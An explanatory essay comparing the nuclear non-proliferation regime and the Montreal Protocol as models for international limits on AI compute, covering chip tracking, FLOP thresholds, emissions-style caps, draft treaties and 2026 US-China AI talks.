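# Nuclear and Ozone Treaties as Models for Governing AI Compute

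## Compute, the nuclear regime and the ozone regime

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and a few senior officials have proposed that states oversee or limit it by international agreement, and many of them borrow from one of two older treaty systems. One is the treaties, inspections and export rules that developed around nuclear weapons. The other is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states stopped making most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

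### Chips, FLOP and weights

"Compute" can mean a stock of machines or the calculations they perform. The machines are AI chips, processors designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Calculations are counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run, the computation that produces a model, is measured in total FLOP.

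Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, in a number format common in training. If it averages 40 per cent of that over a long run, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. That is about a month for 1,000 chips or three days for 10,000. An inspector who counts chips can therefore work out the most their owner could have computed in a given period, but not what the owner actually computed. Enforcing a rule on the size of training runs also requires evidence of how the chips were used.

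During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts its data well. Running the finished model is called inference. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took, though the same chips can do both. The weights fit in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. That is a large part of why proposals concentrate on training, when there is still an industrial operation to stop.

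Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give the usual reasons for regulating compute rather than data or algorithms. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work.) Chips are physical objects and easy to detect, and cloud companies already track how much computing their customers do. Every AI system needs computing power, so a cap would still apply if the favoured architecture changed. Few organisations could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model; the paper cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could then have done so. Even fewer companies produce the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced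 ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print their finest features.

The case depends on compute remaining a good proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that this could make a fixed threshold useless. They propose lowering the threshold over time, but each reduction would bring more computers and more owners under the rule, and the small number of owners was one of the original attractions of regulating compute.

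### The nuclear regime

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) relays the common explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Over the next half century, states instead built a regime piecemeal. Its three main parts serve different purposes.

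The best-known nuclear treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being, provided they negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members renounce nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology if they accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. They declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks these declarations with seals, cameras and inspectors. Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

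Nuclear export controls have no treaty of their own. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which materials and equipment they will sell, to whom and on what conditions. The group's guidelines are not legally binding. When they work, it is because there are few suppliers and each applies them through its own export licences.

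Neither arrangement limited the size of the superpowers' own arsenals. Washington and Moscow did that in bilateral agreements, including the first strategic arms accord of 1972, the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and New START in 2010, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though much of that decline is due to the end of the Cold War. New START expired in February 2026. That November, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won. Their declaration does not itself limit arsenals. The same article reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "very robust discussion"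 on containing the growth of arsenals.

The parts of the nuclear regime are best considered separately, because people who recommend "the nuclear model" for AI usually have only one of them in mind. An inspectorate for data centres would imitate the IAEA. American restrictions on selling chips to China resemble supplier controls. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the size of training runs would be closest to the arsenal treaties, which required two rivals that each had something to give up.

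### The ozone regime

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would rise into the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments took eleven years to reach a first treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985. It committed its members to research and information exchange and provided a procedure for adding binding protocols later, but it set no limits. Within two months British scientists published measurements of a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole".

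The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Its original terms were modest. Industrial countries would halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by the end of the century and freeze those of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. The Protocol is important because its members went on to strengthen it. At London in 1990 they turned the halving into a complete phase-out and set up a fund to pay poorer countries' conversion costs. At Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the end date for CFCs in industrial countries forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. At Kigali in 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry had adopted largely as substitutes for the banned gases. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the Protocol.

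The results have been good but slow. The parties commission a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition, from the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, found that they had eliminated close to 99 per cent of the controlled substances. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so they keep damaging the ozone layer long after production stops.

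The NPT permanently separates states that may have nuclear weapons from those that may not. The Montreal Protocol holds all countries to the same eventual limits on ozone-depleting substances, but with different deadlines. It also has no inspectors and relies on governments to report their own figures.

### How the comparisons entered the AI debate

Scholars had compared AI with nuclear technology for years, mostly with military uses in mind. The comparison became a practical proposal in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They suggested that an international authority should have powers to inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. In June the UN Secretary-General,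 António Guterres, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a single international laboratory, MAGIC, with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else on training runs above a set amount of compute. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the run worked out above. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs, verify one another's enforcement, keep a directory of chips, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to states that did not join. Most of these measures have precedents in nuclear governance, and Hausenloy and colleagues compared the verification to proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They mentioned the Montreal Protocol only in the conclusion, as proof that countries have agreed to abandon a dangerous technology before.

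The paper offers thin support for the ozone comparison. It covers the move from CFCs to safer HFCs in two sentences and leaves out the problems that HFCs then caused. It also doesn't identify a similar substitute for AI that would do most of the same work at tolerable cost. It argues that AI of a safer design is possible, but acknowledges that there is little evidence for this yet and that such systems would lose to less safe ones in open competition. It also sets aside whether any government would agree to the plan. The paper is useful as a description of what a strict limit on compute would involve, but it does much less to show that the ozone precedent makes such a limit likely.

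By 2025 there was enough writing comparing AI with nuclear technology for Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to survey it systematically. Hatz searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", then followed up the reference lists. The survey included the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and drew recommendations from it. They fall into four groups: studies of the early atomic years, when scientists and statesmen first tried to control the bomb; studies of strategy between rival powers; proposals for international institutions and agreements; and work on domestic safety rules, which draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations.

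The IAEA is among the models this literature discusses most, and most analyses focus on its limits. They cite its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software compared with uranium, the dominance of private firms in AI, and the absence of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Several authors respond by focusing on hardware. Hatz reports an argument by Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control, that verifying an AI treaty might prove no harder than problems inspectors have already solved, if it focuses on chips and the technical methods are ready in time. People looking for historical precedents have also shifted from the 1940s towards the IAEA, the NPT and the arms treaties, which Hatz tentatively links to the speed of AI development.

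Hatz's main conclusion is that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. Writers use it as a source of concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what failed, and evidence that serious people once proposed very radical controls. Few want to copy a whole institution. This conclusion is plausible, but the survey's method favours it. The sample included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so it would have excluded an essay briefly arguing that there are none. The survey shows how people who find the comparison useful apply it. Whether they are right to do so is a separate dispute about what sort of thing compute is.

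### The position in December 2026

There is no binding international limit on compute, either on chips or on calculations. The European Union's AI Act comes closest in form, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies must then meet testing and reporting requirements, but those that do can train models of any size. The United States controls compute unilaterally. In mid-November, its Commerce Department tightened the rules on exporting processors to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These rules target China, which is not a party to them.

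The United States and China held a first round of talks on AI in September 2026, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. At a summit in Washington that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks. The White House's timetable was for a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The leaders also agreed on a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the second round was set for 27 November. It also reported that the preparations ran through the two countries' trade consultations, whereas arms control talks usually go through other channels.

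The agenda was also narrow. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account that Chinese state television runs, listed three aims, none of which was a limit on compute: a common definition of serious risk, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a voice for more countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

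Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the use of AI and would not limit how many data centres either country builds. Trump's position on regulation is unclear. At the same summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but Mint cited a Fox News report that he had said both he and Xi wanted regulations.

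After Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned in an essay of 22 November against handing society over to AI, US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, asked Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027. Wang had asked only that researchers leave what he called the "default path" and build technology that gives people more autonomy. A pause like Ansari's needs a threshold for what counts as advanced development. Hausenloy and colleagues set their threshold in FLOP, and 1,000 of the chips in the example above would cross it in a month.

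## Whether compute is more like a controlled material or an emission

Plutonium and CFCs do harm in different ways. Plutonium is harmless in a guarded store but becomes dangerous when someone who wants a bomb has enough of it, so the nuclear regime tracks who has it and what they make with it. CFCs damage the ozone layer after they escape, and the damage depends on the total amount released, regardless of who released it or in which country.

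Plutonium is a controlled material and a CFC is a pollutant, so a treaty has to count them differently. If compute is like plutonium, a treaty has to count how much of it any one owner can bring together for one purpose. If it is like a CFC, the treaty has to count the world total, and governments can let owners settle among themselves who uses how much.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the risk from AI to that from nuclear and biological weapons, because it includes a chance of human extinction, and to environmental problems, because limiting it may sacrifice economic benefits in the short term. Both comparisons are fair, but the second concerns only the economic cost of limiting the risk. It leaves open whether harm from compute accumulates the way harm from CFCs does, which depends on whether one is looking at the chips, the calculations or the weights.

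### Chips as uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an appendix that compares the production chains for enriched uranium and AI models. Uranium ore is made into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment then raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium can fuel power stations, while highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which are then used to train models below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor it. Both chains also have a numerical measure of quality, which is the level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

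The main attraction of treating compute as a controlled material is that chips can be counted and tracked. Sastry and colleagues suggest following them from the factory to the data centre with serial numbers and inspections, much as the IAEA follows uranium. They admit that inspectors would lose radiation detection, one of their best tools, because chips are not radioactive. Chips are therefore harder to find at a port, and inspectors could not match radiation to known material properties, as much nuclear inspection does with uranium and plutonium.

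A more basic problem is that training a model does not use up chips. Uranium ends up in the product, so an inspector at an enrichment plant can add up what arrived, what left and what is still there, and ask about any shortfall. A data centre that has just trained a forbidden model holds the same chips it would hold if it had spent the month on drug research, so even a perfect register of chips would show nothing missing.

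### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues correct for this in a footnote. Data is the material being processed, and a chip is where the processing happens. So a chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. Training corresponds to enrichment, and the weights are the enriched product.

Comparing chips to centrifuges works better, because the output of an enrichment plant, like the FLOP total of a data centre, depends on how many machines it has, how well they work and how long they run. Non-proliferation specialists already think about centrifuges this way. Sastry and colleagues note that enrichment capacity is the main determinant of breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The same centrifuges can also make reactor fuel or bomb material,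 much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

Compute also resembles uranium in that work already done carries over. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes more than half of the separation work needed to reach bomb grade, so a state with a stock of reactor fuel has a head start. Similarly, a developer who begins with an existing model benefits from the computation used to train it, which would not be counted under a rule that covered only new FLOP.

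People who use the analogy do not always say which version they mean. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an international AI agency backed by an agreement on chips, and includes the same diagram as Sastry and colleagues. The diagram's title likens training to enrichment, but its caption pairs chips with uranium. A government that followed the caption would count chips, but if it followed the title it would also want to know what the chips were computing, a far more intrusive demand on a company or a rival state.

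The comparison between chips and centrifuges fails because their products differ. Enriched uranium can be in only one place at a time, and two bombs need twice as much of it as one, whereas model weights are a file that can be copied. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights. The nearest candidate would be publishing a bomb design, but a design has often not been enough for a state to get the bomb, because the state must still produce the fissile material. Someone with moderate skill in machine learning can use released weights without paying for the training run. Controls on chips therefore work best for models whose owners keep the weights secret and can protect them from theft.

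### FLOP as emissions

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph focuses on the calculations instead. Cloud companies already meter and bill compute by the chip-hour, so a regulator could measure it much as regulators measure carbon emissions at the smokestack. The regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and issue permits that developers could trade.

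Caps on emissions work because the harm is proportional to the total amount released. Ten factories that each release a tonne of CFC-11 do the same damage as one factory that releases ten tonnes. A regulator therefore needs to know only the total, and factories can trade permits without changing the damage to the ozone layer.

Ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each use the same total compute as one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But the ten runs produce ten models of roughly similar ability, while the single large run would normally produce one that is more capable than any of them. If some dangerous ability first appears between those two sizes, only the large run produces a model with it.

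Dividing the same total compute among more developers can also increase the risk. Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is already dangerous in the wrong hands, and that every developer has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. With ten independent developers, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single developer with one large model. These figures are invented, but they show that total compute alone does not determine the risk.

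A cap on total compute and a cap per run therefore restrict different things. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per run forbids a run of 10²⁶ but allows any number of runs of 10²⁵. An annual limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on the total allows either the one large run or ten of the small ones, but not an eleventh. The limit per run makes more sense if the worry is an ability that no model has yet, and the limit on the total if the worry is the spread of existing abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that most treaty proposals rely on thresholds for training compute, which suggests that the proposals are mostly meant to address new abilities. A cap per run also needs a rule against splitting a run into stages. Otherwise a developer could stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, save the weights and call the next stage a new run, and would have the 10²⁶ model after ten stages. Christoph lists the splitting of workloads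 among the problems that a permit scheme would face.

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and proposes weighting it, so that developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount. The Montreal Protocol also weights gases, since a tonne of one can destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another. But a gas's weighting depends on its molecule and is the same whoever releases it. To set Christoph's weightings, a regulator would have to assess who is using the compute and what they are making, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium.

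### Harms that grow with the total

Some harms from compute do add up, most obviously those from generating electricity. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a cap on the FLOP that companies use to run their models, partly to cut emissions and partly to reward efficient smaller firms. It estimates that an average query to a model with half a trillion weights takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 2.5 billion queries a day, OpenAI would use close to 10²⁷ FLOP a year on inference, about what the largest training runs are approaching. The electricity for those queries would produce around 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day.

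Carbon emissions from computing add up just as CFC emissions do. FLOP are only a rough proxy for them, though, because the same calculation emits less on a cleaner grid or a better chip. Bornstein and Bedi themselves mention that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. If carbon were the only concern, capping it directly would be simpler.

The number of copies of a model being run is closer to what treaty writers worry about. A model that can find flaws in software does limited damage on one chip, but on a million chips it can search roughly a million times as much code. The harm from fraud, propaganda and perhaps the replacement of workers also grows with the total compute spent on running models. Limiting the size of training runs does little to reduce these harms once a capable model exists.

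At least one detailed proposal, Plan A, would limit total compute. It is a scenario from the group that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes a passage in which countries agree to cap their total production of robots and compute. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production could still grow fourfold a year, and the American cap for 2032 would be the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that many chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP every half second. Hausenloy and colleagues would forbid a training run of that size. A country could therefore stay within a cap on its total compute and still carry out enormous training runs, unless a separate rule prevented them.

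Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the total stock of compute also matters because a larger stock would speed up an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems and each advance speeds up the next. Plan A would halt software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Its designers estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times faster than in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster.

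The estimate implies that speed rises with roughly the 0.7 power of compute, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7. Doubling the chips would make the explosion about 1.6 times as fast, so speed grows with total compute but less than proportionally. The estimate is a guess about something that has never happened. *Plan A by AI 2040* disputes that speed is a major cause of the danger, and suggests that what people know about controlling AI when the explosion starts could matter more. Forethought also worries about how many separate projects could set off an explosion, which makes it important who holds the chips, as it is with nuclear material.

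The table compares compute with the two substances on the properties that matter most here.

| | Fissile material | CFCs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock or flow | A stock | A stock in equipment, then a flow into the air | Chips are a stock, FLOP a flow, and weights a stock that anyone with a copy can use |
| Does the harm add up? | No: it depends on whether one holder has enough for a bomb | Yes, wherever the release happens | Yes for energy use and mass deployment; no for the ability of a single model |
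| Private benefit | Electricity, or military power for a state | Cooling, foam and propellants; nobody gains from the release itself | Large, and it comes from the calculation itself |
| Range of uses | Narrow | Narrow | Very wide |
| Persistence | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years | Roughly 50 to 100 years in the air for the main gases | Several useful years for a chip; no limit for weights |
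| Copyability | None | None | Chips need an advanced factory; weights cost almost nothing to copy |

A regulator that restricted compute would be restricting what customers pay for. CFC emissions, by contrast, were waste that no refrigerator owner wanted, and a company that found another gas could stop them and keep its business.

### CFC banks and released weights

Manufacturers sealed CFCs into refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, where they leak out over decades or escape when somebody scraps the equipment. Specialists call these stocks "banks". The phase-out schedules that Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) counts among the reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success covered new supply and did not require anyone to empty the banks, so emissions continued after production had stopped. To prevent those emissions, a government has to find old equipment, recover the gas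 and destroy it, which is closer to securing a dangerous material than to limiting an emission.

Installed chips are a similar bank. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP in five years, so sixteen of them perform about 10²⁴. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would go on computing for years. The parallel isn't exact, because a refrigerator holds a fixed amount of gas that leaks away, whereas a chip can keep calculating until it fails or costs more to run than it earns.

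Released weights are more like gas that has already escaped than a controlled material. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply with some further training. Many models just one generation behind the leading ones are free to download.

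Plan A treats these models much as the Montreal Protocol treated the banks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan, explains that after 2030 the United States and China would stop large companies from training new models with open weights, but nobody would try to hunt down the old ones.

Weights still differ from a pollutant in what they do after they escape. CFCs disperse, damage the ozone layer without anyone's help and eventually break down. A model does nothing until somebody runs it, so the harm still depends on who has it. Running one copy takes few chips, but running a million takes a great many. Governments that control large data centres can therefore partly limit mass use of a released model, though they have almost no control over a person who needs only one copy.

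### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, is the most complete criticism of the nuclear comparison. It argues that AI is too general a technology, that it has no input governments can deny to others, and that its strategic value increases gradually, while a nuclear weapon's value comes all at once.

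One reply is Hatz's conclusion that the comparison need not be close to be useful. That is true, but it concedes most of the essay's argument, which is against copying nuclear institutions. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, who presents a draft treaty, claims only a little more, citing both the NPT and the Montreal Protocol as signs that states have done similar things "to some extent" and warning against presenting the draft treaty as normal. Anyone who wants to defend a closer comparison has to answer the objections.

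On generality, the essay points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and that the most important use of fission in world politics is the bomb, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has sought arrangements with nearly 50 countries on that basis. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero slightly overstate how clear the nuclear line is. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in its power stations, so the line needs some policing, though it is still more useful than having no line at all.

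Critics concerned with civil liberties go further, arguing that strict control over chips would intrude on a vast number of harmless users and give whoever ran the system a dangerous amount of power. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, but inspectors can monitor the uranium used to generate it without monitoring everyone who uses it. Chips are themselves general-purpose, and these critics say there is no known technical way to identify dangerous computations while keeping the rest private.

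Astral Codex Ten answers the objection by comparing chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspection, which inconveniences them but hardly affects anyone else. Plan A's rules would apply mainly to data-centre chips, which cost around $40,000 each, and to the companies that make and house them. Plan A's designers estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, so regulators could leave laptops alone for now.

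That deals with the fear that every laptop would need a licence. It is less convincing about data centres, because Plan A would also make those that train AI publish the size of their runs and be able to prove what code they are running. Checking calculations is more intrusive than keeping a register of chips, which is a modest intrusion, but somebody has to do it if chips are like centrifuges. Hatz describes a possible solution from a study by Hickey, which draws on the 1987 missile treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. If engineers can do that, inspectors would need to look at much less.

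The sources disagree about excludability partly because they are discussing different things. The AI Frontiers essay argues that plutonium and enriched uranium have no counterpart in AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Sastry and colleagues call excludability a main attraction of governing compute, but they mean the hardware, and they agree that data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. The essay is right about trained models, but its evidence on chips shows only that controls are imperfect, which is a weaker claim than that chips can't be controlled.

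Nuclear controls are imperfect too. Uranium ore is fairly common, although the essay says that nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". Most states lack the industry to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. Pakistan and North Korea both acquired that industry despite the controls, but the controls delayed them. The essay accepts that export controls on chips can also cause delay, and the length of that delay depends on how easily others can replace the present suppliers.

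The last objection concerns how the benefit grows as the technology improves. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position, and the essay cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much that first weapon matters. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which are useful in proportion to how well they work. Klyman and Piliero agree, and list advantages that never plateau among the features that distinguish AI from nuclear weapons.

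This is a good description of present systems. But it weakens the case for the nuclear precedent more than the case for treaties in general, since the damage from CFCs was also a matter of degree and governments dealt with it by cutting quantities in stages. The nuclear regime also has to deal with matters of degree. Enrichment ranges from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to more than 90 per cent in weapons, and the 20 per cent threshold the IAEA uses for highly enriched uranium is a convention.

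The essay also makes an exception for superintelligence, because such a breakthrough might give its creator a lasting advantage and so give AI an all-or-nothing value. But it calls superintelligence "ambiguous and unproven" and recommends governing AI through standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were writing specifically about superintelligence when they suggested something like an IAEA. On this point the two sides disagree mainly about whether superintelligence is likely, which does not depend on the properties of uranium.

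## What is measured, and where the limits are set

The nuclear regime counts kilograms of specific materials, and the ozone regime counts tonnes of gas, weighted by the damage each gas does. Most proposals for limiting AI count the FLOP used in a training run. A kilogram of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was in 1970, but each year developers can build more capable models with the same number of FLOP. People negotiating a compute limit would therefore have to agree on how to change it as well as where to set it.

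### Kilograms of nuclear material

The basic unit of nuclear safeguards is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Below 20 per cent it rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further. These amounts allow for losses in processing and machining, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

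A significant quantity sets how small a loss inspectors must be able to notice. At each facility, they aim to establish that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period. It isn't a legal maximum. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 5,000 significant quantities, without breaking any rule. A FLOP threshold in a draft AI treaty, by contrast, is a limit that developers may not pass, or may pass only with permission.

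The values were never meant to be exact. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces them to an advisory group of safeguards experts who submitted them to the agency in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that had been criticizing the values for a decade. In August 1994 the NRDC called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and about 3 kg of uranium-235.

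The group based its case on its own estimates that a state with little technical skill would need about 3 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton explosion and 6 kg for a 20-kiloton one, roughly the force of the Nagasaki bomb. A highly skilled state would need only 1 kg and 3 kg respectively. All four amounts are below the agency's 8 kg, though that figure also covers processing losses. The eightfold cut makes most sense if the worry is a skilled designer who would settle for a small bomb. The 8 kg figure is much closer to what a first, crude weapon like the Nagasaki bomb would need.

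The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Moore explains that the IAEA has not followed because halving its figure would require inspections about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political argument among its members. The 8 kg figure therefore partly reflects what states will pay for.

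A tiny change in enrichment across the 20 per cent line can triple the number of significant quantities counted in a stock of uranium. Cochran points out that 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity on the scale for low enriched uranium. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or three significant quantities on the scale for highly enriched uranium.

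### Tonnes weighted by ozone damage

The weight that the Montreal Protocol gives each gas is its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage a tonne of it does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12, once the usual refrigerant in cars and household refrigerators, has an ODP of 1.0. HCFC-22, a common gas in air conditioners, has an ODP of 0.055, because most of it breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. A country that produced 100 tonnes of each would report:

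100 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.055 = 105.5 ODP-tonnes

The weights are scientific estimates, and the parties can correct them. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, lowered the ozone-depleting potential (ODP) of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, from 0.7 to 0.6. This corrected the estimate of the damage the gas does, and the next estimate was unlikely to differ much.

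ODP-tonnes measure only ozone depletion. HFCs have an ODP of zero, so their effect on the climate did not appear in the accounts. To control them, the parties had to adopt a second set of weights based on warming. Similarly, a total of 10²⁵ FLOP does not indicate whether the resulting model is good at translation or at designing viruses.

### FLOP thresholds in laws and draft treaties

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while two American rules have used 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California law of September 2025 uses the same number and requires developers of larger models to publish information about them and notify the state of serious safety incidents. None of the three rules has capped the size of a training run.

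Draft treaties generally set lower thresholds and attach bans to them. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, presents a text drafted with Akash Wasil under which states would regulate developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP (the Danger Threshold) and prohibit systems above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Moratorium Threshold). *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could exceed 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety and control measures existed.

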